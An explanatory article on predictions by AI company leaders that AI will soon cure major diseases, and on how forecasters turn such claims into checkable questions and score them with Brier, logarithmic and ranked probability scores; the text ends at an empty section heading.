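# Predictions that AI will soon solve major scientific problems: how to forecast them and how to score the ones that come partly true

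## What has been predicted, and by whom?

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies predict that their systems will soon solve scientific problems that have held researchers up for decades. They mention medicine most often, speaking of ending most disease and, in one case, of doubling the human lifespan. Research on forecasting offers tools for judging such predictions, both when they are made and years later, when they may have come only partly true. These tools work only if a prediction makes clear what will happen and by when, and the public statements vary a good deal in how clear they are about both.

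*Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past* (Financial Express) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a video for investors on November 10, 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. In the video, chief executive Dario Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark along with objections from doctors and a former German health minister. Amodei had published a longer and more careful version of the same prediction two years earlier.

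### The 2024 essay

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with "powerful AI". He prefers this term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds imprecise. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment remotely. It exists in millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

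Amodei was predicting what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so the definition of powerful AI determines when that period begins. He deliberately set aside the question of when powerful AI would arrive, though he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

Amodei's central claim was that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei inferred that a shortage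 of talent limits discovery, and that a vast supply of it would raise the rate tenfold or more. He thought a century of progress in a single year was very unlikely, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

He then listed what that much progress might bring:

| Area | What Amodei expected within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Exceptions he allowed |
|---|---|---|
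| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains; full eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer; cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Very effective prevention, and cures for most of it | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
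| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune and other ailments | Improved treatment | None specified |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, "probably" | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |

He added what he called biological freedom, meaning control over weight, appearance and reproduction.

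Most of the predictions on the list extend past trends and then speed them up. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century's worth of progress might double it again. Amodei argued that human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century, because cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. The 95% cancer figure is more ambitious than that argument suggests. A steady 2% annual decline lowers the death rate by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and takes nearly 150 years to reach 95%. The prediction therefore depends on either AI exceeding the stated compression or human researchers speeding up without it.

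Amodei called the contents of the essay guesses and said that everything in it "could very easily be wrong". He wrote that the list of medical outcomes had no rigorous method behind it and would almost certainly be wrong in its details. He meant to convey the general scale of the change.

### From the essay to the video

Amodei made several other statements between these two. In July 2026 he told the health news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years' worth of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. In an August post on X, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, he wrote that it would "actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". That same month he conceded that the industry had not yet kept its big promises, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits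 AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026). The video followed in November.

The largest change is that the prediction no longer depends on when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 every date did, so if powerful AI had taken until 2035, cures in 2045 would still have matched the essay. Amodei attached no such condition to the sentence in the video. He did go on to say that "if we do this right" AI could bring an age of miracles, and Financial Express also reports his view that companies must manage the technology's risks. But that proviso belongs to a different sentence, and it is hard to say what would count as doing it right. Dropping the condition makes the prediction bolder and also easier to check, since the decade now runs from a known day.

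The deadline has hardly moved. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, the earliest date Amodei considered, the essay's window would have run from 2031 to 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 ends in November 2036, so the date that went with an aggressive timeline in 2024 is now the only one given. It also leaves little slack. The essay's rate is about ten years of progress per year, a pace that Amodei told STAT had not yet begun. If the full programme needs at least five years at that pace, the pace has to be reached by late 2031.

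Amodei's confidence rose as well. "Seem possible" and "probably" gave way to "will be", with an "I think" in the middle. He also predicted larger outcomes, most clearly for heart disease. In 2024 he included it in a catch-all group of ailments for which he expected better treatment, but in 2026 he predicted it would become a relic. The later sentence also omits his exceptions for rare cancers and existing Alzheimer's damage. Some of this may reflect the format more than a change of mind, since a minute of speech has less room for exceptions than a long essay.

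Anthropic's written documents for the same share sale are more cautious. Constantin quotes a letter in which the seven co-founders wrote of "potentially curing" major diseases. Their list includes rare genetic and infectious diseases but omits mental illness. In the prospectus, the legal document that describes the shares to buyers, the company gave no assurance that the benefits it expects will materialize (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Companies routinely include such disclaimers, so the wording is weak evidence of what Amodei privately believes. Still, the video, the letter and the prospectus present the same hope to investors with three different levels of confidence.

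### Hassabis, Altman and Musk

Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". He meant this to include the big questions in science, "all of them".

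His best-known medical prediction comes from an April 2025 appearance on the American television programme 60 Minutes. Asked whether AI could end all disease, he said this was "within reach", maybe "within the next decade or so", and added "I don't see why not", as quoted by Business Today (2025). The prediction is less definite than it sounds, because the end of all disease could be within reach in 2035 without having been achieved, and "maybe" and "or so" make the date looser still.

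On the same programme, Hassabis made a narrower claim. He said that designing a single drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence*). That estimate covers finding a drug, not the whole time from idea to patient. In a June 2026 interview with Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, he said that a drug found by AI would still have to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials, the studies in people that show whether a treatment is safe and works.

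Hassabis has given different time frames for different predictions. He told Nickson that AGI was likely around 2030, give or take a year. Earlier, in February 2026, he had told Fortune (2026) that a new golden age of discovery was 10 to 15 years away. Neither estimate is a date for the end of disease, though the three predictions are easily confused.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that "we will see diseases cured at an unprecedented rate thanks to AI". Topol (2026) quotes him in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, in a survey of what AI leaders expect from medicine, and complains that the specifics remain vague. Altman's prediction is much weaker than Amodei's. Depending on which earlier period is used for comparison, a modest number of new cures could be enough to make it true, and cancer could still be a leading cause of death.

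Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has claimed that AI will give everyone medical care as good as the US president's, according to NDTV. News reports often group this with the predictions of Amodei and Hassabis, but Musk's prediction is about who gets good care. It could come true without any new cures if AI spread today's best medicine to people who now go without it, and it could fail despite many new cures if most people could not afford them.

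### The five parts of a prediction

Taking these statements apart shows what each would need before anyone could hold its author to it. A complete prediction has five parts:

- The outcome is what will happen, for example that people stop dying of cancer.
- The size is how much of it will happen: a 10% fall in deaths, or 95%, and in one country or everywhere.
- The deadline is the date by which it will happen.
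- The condition is anything that has to happen first. If it never does, the prediction does not apply.
- The stated confidence is how sure the speaker claims to be, ideally as a number.

Here is how the main statements compare:

| Statement | Outcome | Size | Deadline | Condition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | A list of diseases prevented, treated or cured; longer life | 95% or more for cancer, 150 years for lifespan, otherwise "most" or "nearly all" | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Powerful AI arrives and all goes right | Guesses; no number |
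| Amodei, August 2026 | Curing disease becomes possible | "Most" human disease | About 5 to 10 years | Missing | Firm; no number |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four kinds of illness become relics | Missing | Less than a decade | Loose: "if we do this right" | "I think"; no number |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease comes within reach | All disease | "Maybe" a decade or so | Missing | "I don't see why not"; no number |
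| Altman | Faster cures | "Unprecedented", with no baseline | Missing | Missing | Firm; no number |
| Musk | Care at the level of the US president's | Everyone | Missing | Missing | Firm; no number |

The 2024 essay is the most complete, even though its author hedged it most heavily. Nobody in the table gave a probability. Hassabis came closest by giving a range of "plus or minus a year" for his AGI date, but he attached no odds to it.

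Topol also quotes a more specific prediction from Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman thought it "pretty clear" that within a couple of years AI models would diagnose better than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline. His prediction includes an outcome, a rough size and a short deadline. Researchers could test it by giving doctors and models the same cases, although they would first have to agree on which cases and which doctors.

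### How forecasters express and test a prediction

People who study forecasting replace phrases like "I don't see why not" with numbers. A *probability forecast* states how likely an event is, from 0% to 100%. For example, a forecaster might say, "There is a 10% chance that the US cancer death rate in 2036 will be less than half its 2026 level." One listener may take "I don't see why not" to mean a 30% chance and another a 90% chance, and a number removes this ambiguity. It also lets a forecaster be partly right. Someone who said 10% has not simply failed if the event occurs, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

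One event is therefore little evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good. The usual test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance came true, and the same pattern holds at 20% and at 90%. Testing this requires dozens of forecasts at least. Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

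That 30% is a *base rate*, the frequency with which events of the same kind have happened. Forecasters usually start with one and then adjust for whatever is different this time. For cancer, they might count how often deaths from any major disease have fallen by 95% within ten years, or extend the current trend. At 2% a year, the cancer death rate drops by about 18% in a decade. A 95% drop would require a fall of about 26% every year. The dispute over Amodei's prediction is largely about the size of the adjustment. He thinks powerful AI would end the old pattern, while a sceptic wants to see the pattern start to change first.

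Some people forecast much better than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues popularized the word *superforecaster* for the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded in the early 2010s. Unlike "expert" or "visionary", the label requires a measured record of unusual accuracy. Most of the tournament's questions concerned world politics and closed within about a year, so a good record there does not guarantee skill at ten-year forecasts about biology.

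A *forecasting platform* is a website that collects and records such forecasts. Someone posts a question with a closing date and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what counts as a yes. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and the site combines them. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. When the question closes, the platform uses the criteria to settle it.

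## How is a broad promise turned into claims that can be checked?

Someone has to rewrite the AI leaders' statements as questions with resolution criteria before a forecasting platform can post them. Otherwise, nobody would know how to settle them at the deadline. Amodei's prediction about cancer is a good example to work through because in 2024 he attached a percentage to it, and in 2026 he added a date.

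### Rewriting the cancer prediction

The shortest form of the prediction is that AI will eliminate most cancer. "Most" could mean most types of cancer, most new cases or most deaths. There are more than a hundred types, and a handful of common ones cause a large share of the deaths. Curing dozens of rare cancers could therefore eliminate most types but barely change the death rate. A question about all cancers combined avoids this problem because it weights each type by the number of people it affects.

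Combining them also helps with Amodei's exception for rare, difficult cancers. Unless someone lists the exceptions in advance, a defender of the prediction could later describe any cancer that was still deadly as difficult. A 95% threshold makes the list unnecessary because it already allows 5% of deaths to continue. But pancreatic cancer alone causes about 8% of US cancer deaths, so the total could not fall by 95% if that disease stayed as deadly as it is now.

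The next choice is whether to measure new cases (incidence), deaths (mortality) or both, since one can change without the other. A drug that cures existing tumours reduces deaths without changing how many people get cancer. A vaccine that prevents tumours reduces new cases first and deaths some years later. Better screening can raise the number of recorded cases, because doctors find tumours they would otherwise have missed. Amodei's essay mentioned both cases and deaths, so a faithful version of its prediction needs a question on each.

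The writer also has to pick a place. Amodei named no country, which suggests the whole world, but worldwide figures are estimates because many countries do not reliably record causes of death. The United States has good records, but it also tends to get new drugs early, so a question about the US alone is easier to satisfy. Cancer mostly affects older people, so an ageing population can hide progress. Statisticians correct for this with an age-adjusted rate, which is what the death rate would be if the mix of ages had stayed the same.

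The question still needs a date and a data source. The deadline in Amodei's video falls in November 2036. Death statistics cover whole calendar years, so 2036 is the closest match, and the question has to stay open until that year's figures come out. The data source determines what counts as a case. American cancer registries, for instance, leave out the most common skin cancers.

Here is the prediction after each round of choices:

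1. AI will eliminate most cancer.
2. Deaths from all cancers combined will fall by at least 95%.
3. The age-adjusted US death rate from all cancers combined will fall by at least 95%.
4. The age-adjusted US death rate from all cancers combined will be at least 95% lower in 2036 than in 2026, according to the national death statistics of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The wording at the second step leaves out AI because whether cancer deaths fell is a separate question from whether AI caused the fall, and statistics can show only whether deaths fell.

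These choices can decide the result. Suppose that by 2036 new treatments have cut the age-adjusted US cancer death rate by 60%, while the rate of new US cases has fallen by 15% and the worldwide death rate by 20%. Five versions of the prediction would then resolve like this:

| Version of "most cancer will be eliminated" | What happened in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The US death rate falls by at least half | Down 60% | Yes |
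| The US death rate falls by at least 95% | Down 60% | No |
| The US rate of new cases falls by at least half | Down 15% | No |
| The worldwide death rate falls by at least half | Down 20% | No |
| Most US patients live at least five years after diagnosis | True before 2026 | Yes |

The last version is too loose to test anything, because the five-year survival rate for all cancers together in the United States is already about 70%. A threshold of a 15% fall in the cancer death rate over the decade would also be too low, because it would mostly test whether the old trend of about 2% a year continued.

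A question writer can ask about several thresholds, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and forecasters give a probability for each. If the fall is 60%, the first two questions resolve as yes and the last two as no.

### When does the clock start?

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's 2024 essay begin only when powerful AI arrives, and he did not say who would decide whether it had arrived.

One set of independent estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

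In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and when they would agree if they did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance. If they do agree, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

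The 2050 date is the median for only the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%.

If powerful AI arrived on each of these dates, the essay's cures would come due at very different times:

| Powerful AI arrives | Basis for the date | Cures due |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Earliest date Amodei considered | 2031 to 2036 |
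| 2039 | 25% point of the experts' forecast | 2044 to 2049 |
| 2047 | Superforecasters' median | 2052 to 2057 |
| 2050 | Experts' median | 2055 to 2060 |
| 2065 | 75% point of the experts' forecast | 2070 to 2075 |

With a start in 2050, a prediction from 2024 could stay open for 36 years, and without a start it could never fail.

LEAP's dates are only a rough guide to powerful AI, because the two definitions differ. In every mainly non-physical occupation, LEAP's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. Amodei set a higher standard of ability, that of a Nobel Prize winner, but only in most relevant fields. He did not require the system to be on sale, so a company could have powerful AI in its own laboratory before LEAP's AGI existed.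 LEAP's AGI could also come first, because a system could outperform most accountants and lawyers and still fall well short of the best biologists. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes LEAP's standard in two ways, since a footnote to the same results refers to top human performance rather than the 90th percentile.

People could disagree about when the forecast period began. Amodei's definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI can now do, so a critic in 2036 might argue that the period began in 2026 and is over. A defender might answer that in 2026 AI could not yet do everything else in the definition, so the period began in 2031.

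The simplest remedy is to use a calendar date, as Amodei did in the video. Someone who wants to keep the condition can name a judge (LEAP uses a majority of its panel) and set a date after which the question lapses.

It also helps to split the prediction in two. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2040 and a 20% chance that, if it does, US cancer deaths fall by 95% within the next ten years. The chance that both happen is then 10%. When two forecasters disagree about the total, the separate numbers show whether they disagree about AI or about biology.

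### Did AI solve the problem?

Amodei predicted that AI would cause the fall in cancer, so someone also has to judge how much of any fall is due to AI. This judgement, called attribution, is hard even in mathematics, where there are no clinical trials to wait for and a computer can check the result.

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had a solution when the panellists made their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues set out the criteria for a yes:

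- The Clay Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution.
- AI found it, or the people who found it testify that AI gave them substantial help.
- If people found it with AI's help, at least three of five mathematicians who specialize in the field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

If there is no credible report from Clay by the date in question, the answer is no.

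The panellists read even these careful criteria differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that those who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work by people and AI. Those who gave low probabilities were stricter, and one pointed out that AI's help is not enough if people could have managed without it. Some of the spread between their forecasts therefore came from how they read the question rather than how good they expected AI to become.

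They also had to decide what "solved" meant. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who worked on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he took it to mean Clay had accepted the solution under its prize rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. On that reading, a solution had to be published before the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he put the 2027 probability close to zero. Many of the panellists with low forecasts reasoned the same way.

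However, the criteria mention only a credible report that a solution exists, and Clay could report that long before it awards a prize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, that he had found with Claude. Specialists in computer-checked proofs certified it the next day. If Clay merely states during 2027 that the problem has been solved, the answer to the 2027 question is yes on a loose reading, provided the five mathematicians agree about AI's role. On Mayland's reading, the answer is no, even though the proof appeared 13 months before the deadline.

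The five mathematicians would also have to consider what might have happened without AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That supports a yes, but the criteria don't specify whether "could not have been produced" means by Alpöge, by anyone that year, or by anyone ever. The same article mentions a separate study, released the same day, that also claimed a proof. If people had found a correct proof at the same time without AI, it would be hard to argue that the problem needed AI.

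Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) uses a stricter test. It requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication of the result in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge's proof probably doesn't qualify because he helped direct the work, however much of the proof Claude found.

### Who should get the Clay prize?

The Clay Institute has to decide which people, if any, deserve its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* in The Week.

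The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a complete solution published in a refereed journal of worldwide repute or another outlet that Clay approves. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Even if Clay treated the November 2026 release as publication, it could not award the prize before November 2028. The wait might be much longer. It was more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems to have earned a prize so far.

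General acceptance may be harder to judge than it used to be. The proof is correct, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians disagree about the worth of proofs that a computer has checked and no person has read in full. Clay can judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards that discuss a solution. These measure how widely people have taken up a proof, which could come well after a computer has confirmed that it is correct.

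Deciding who gets credit is harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow a prize to go to one solver or several, and to earlier researchers if the solution depends crucially on their published insights. The rules make no provision for AI. Clay could decide that Alpöge earned the prize by choosing the approach and directing the work. It could give a share to mathematicians whose ideas Claude built on, though those ideas may be hard to trace. It could also withhold the prize if it cannot settle the attribution. Clay does not have to explain its decision, and its records stay closed for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

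Joint work can also make it unclear who the author is. When OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the paper listed the company as its author but acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had worked together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

The more of the proof Claude found, the stronger the case for a yes on LEAP's question and the weaker Alpöge's claim to the Clay prize. The Clay Institute could withhold the prize because AI did too much of the work for any person to earn it, so a decision to withhold it would not show that AI had failed to solve the problem.

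### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

Attribution is harder still in medicine, because many people and tools contribute to a drug over many years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues count a drug as AI-discovered only if its developers made significant use of AI, in processes that would probably not have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. For each approved drug, the institute's staff will check what the company has reported about how it found the drug. If they can't decide, at least five outside experts will vote.

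Panellists disagreed about which tools counted as AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their reasoning, most panellists with high forecasts counted a wide range of tools. Some with low forecasts asked whether older statistical methods, which already predict drug properties fairly well, would count.

The background material may have added to the confusion. It cited a count of 67 AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials at the end of 2023. Companies must have started work on most of them well before then, and one panellist took the count as a sign that earlier machine learning qualified too. The material also put the average time from the first clinical trial to approval at 10.5 years. At that pace, a drug approved in 2027 would have entered trials in about 2016, long before the AI in the definition existed, so only an unusually fast drug could meet the strict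 definition by 2027.

The method also relies on what companies choose to disclose. A company may exaggerate AI's part in a discovery to impress investors, or not mention AI at all to protect its methods. If every laboratory eventually uses AI, nearly all new drugs could count as AI-discovered, even if there are no more of them than before and they work no better. A high share of AI-discovered drugs would then be poor evidence for Amodei's prediction, which is about people no longer getting ill or dying.

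### A survey question that went wrong

Even a carefully written question can produce a misleading number. In the first LEAP survey, panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030. AI is a capable assistant under slow progress, an effective collaborator under moderate progress, and under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best human minds and can create cancer cures. The institute then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

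These figures are shares of votes, not probabilities. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, usually has much better than a 55% chance of being elected. The first release of the report by Murphy and colleagues nevertheless presented the figures as probabilities, with a "23% chance" that the world would look most like the rapid scenario.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows how far the chance of rapid progress can be from the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%, made up of 21% from choosing it correctly and 15% from choosing it wrongly.

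The share of panellists who choose "rapid" is a separate quantity. Suppose the forecaster expects it to be 85% if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. The probability-weighted average is 35%, but the most likely single result is 20%. As titotal points out, the better answer depends on how the survey scores it.

Yarrow Bouchard, another writer on the same forum, had spotted the mistake first. After titotal took it up, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but one superforecaster admitted misreading that question, and others may have done the same.

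The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may well disagree about which description fits best, and a vote gives a definite result to score the forecasts against. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also said that the error had no large effect on its main findings, which rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, but neither makes the 23% usable as a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggests asking for that probability directly and adding separate questions about the vote. The spring 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for the probability of a majority vote. Its dates are still forecasts of when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than AGI's arrival.

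### A template for a checkable prediction

MICDE's *A proposed public registry*, from a research institute at the University of Michigan, is a plan for a public list of open scientific problems. Each entry would have a question, the form that an answer should take and a way to verify it. The template below combines these with the five parts of a complete prediction, using the cancer prediction in Amodei's essay as the example:

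| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and size | The age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined falls by at least 95% |
| Place | United States |
| Condition | Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, arrives by the end of 2040; otherwise the question lapses |
| Judge of the condition | A majority vote of a named expert panel, held every December |
| Baseline | The calendar year of the first vote that finds powerful AI has arrived |
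| Deadline | The tenth calendar year after the baseline |
| Data source | National death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| AI's role, as a separate question | Five cancer researchers vote on whether most of the fall would have happened by then without AI |
| Probability | A number from 0% to 100% for each question, with the date of the forecast |

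## How is a forecast with a probability and a date scored?

A forecast that fills in every line of that template ends with a probability, and a score measures how close that probability was to the outcome. Most scoring methods come from weather forecasting, where forecasters learn the outcome within a day or two. Predictions about AI are harder to score because they can remain unresolved for decades and often don't include a probability.

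### The Brier score

The standard score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", which meant choosing the forecast that would score best instead of the one they believed. In its usual modern form, the score for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (p − y)²

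Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Brier's original version added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

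The formula leaves forecasters no reason to shade their numbers. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. Statisticians call any score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

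Some simpler scores lack this property. The linear score, for example, is the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened, so higher is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.58 for forecasting 70% and 0.70 for forecasting 100%. It therefore encourages exaggeration, yet the linear score remains in common use, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

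A hit rate counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this measure cannot distinguish a forecast of 51% from one of 99%.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also proper:

Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

The two scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible:

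| Probability given to an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score is nearly the same for forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, although the second puts the event at a tenth of the probability. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, and no number of good forecasts afterward can offset it.

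The difference matters for rare events. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0% will get a better Brier score on average than one who says 3%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the general rule that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. This would be a flaw in a contest about scientific breakthroughs, because people could do well by forecasting 0% for every one.

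Among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They also note that two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Whoever runs a comparison should therefore choose the score before the results come in.

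### Scoring a forecast of when

A forecast of a date can be broken into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event will happen by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The *ranked probability score* adds up the Brier scores for these questions.

Suppose two forecasters give these chances that AI will solve a certain problem by the end of each year:

| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
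| A | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 90% |

If the solution comes in 2029, the answer is no for 2027 and yes for the other two dates. The scores are:

A: 0.05² + (1 − 0.15)² + (1 − 0.50)² = 0.975
B: 0.30² + (1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.90)² = 0.26

B does much better. Other outcomes give different results:

| When the solution comes | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | 1.875 | 0.66 |
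| In 2029 | 0.975 | 0.26 |
| In 2035 | 0.275 | 0.46 |
| Not by the end of 2040 | 0.275 | 1.26 |

B was far more confident than A that a solution would come by 2040, but A still scores better if it comes in 2035, because B expected it sooner. A's score is the same in the last two rows because A gave even odds of a solution by 2040.

The logarithmic score can also handle dates, but it uses only the probability given to the period in which the event happened. A gave the years 2028 to 2030 a 10% chance and B gave them 30%, so a solution in 2029 would score A 2.30 and B 1.20. A's score would be the same whether the other 90% was on the early 2030s or on the next century. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this as a lack of sensitivity to distance. The ranked probability score gives credit for probability placed on nearby periods.

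The three dates in the example are arbitrary, and each counts equally even though ten years separate the last two. The *continuous ranked probability score* removes this problem by using every possible date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t. H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For dates, the score is in years. A forecaster who was certain of 2035 scores 6 if the event happens in 2029, which is the size of the error. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly from 2030 to 2040 scores 0.8 if the event happens in the middle of that range and 3.3 if it happens at the start. A forecaster who was certain of the midpoint would score 0 and 5 in those two cases.

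For an event that may never happen, the scorer has to stop counting at some date. Suppose the count for A and B runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040, and their probabilities start at zero and rise in a straight line between the dates they gave. If the solution comes at the end of 2029, A scores 5.4 years and B scores 1.3. If there is no solution by the end of 2040, A scores 1.2 and B scores 6.4. The winners are the same as before, but the gaps are wider because the long period from 2030 to 2040 now counts in full.

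### Comparing a forecaster with a baseline

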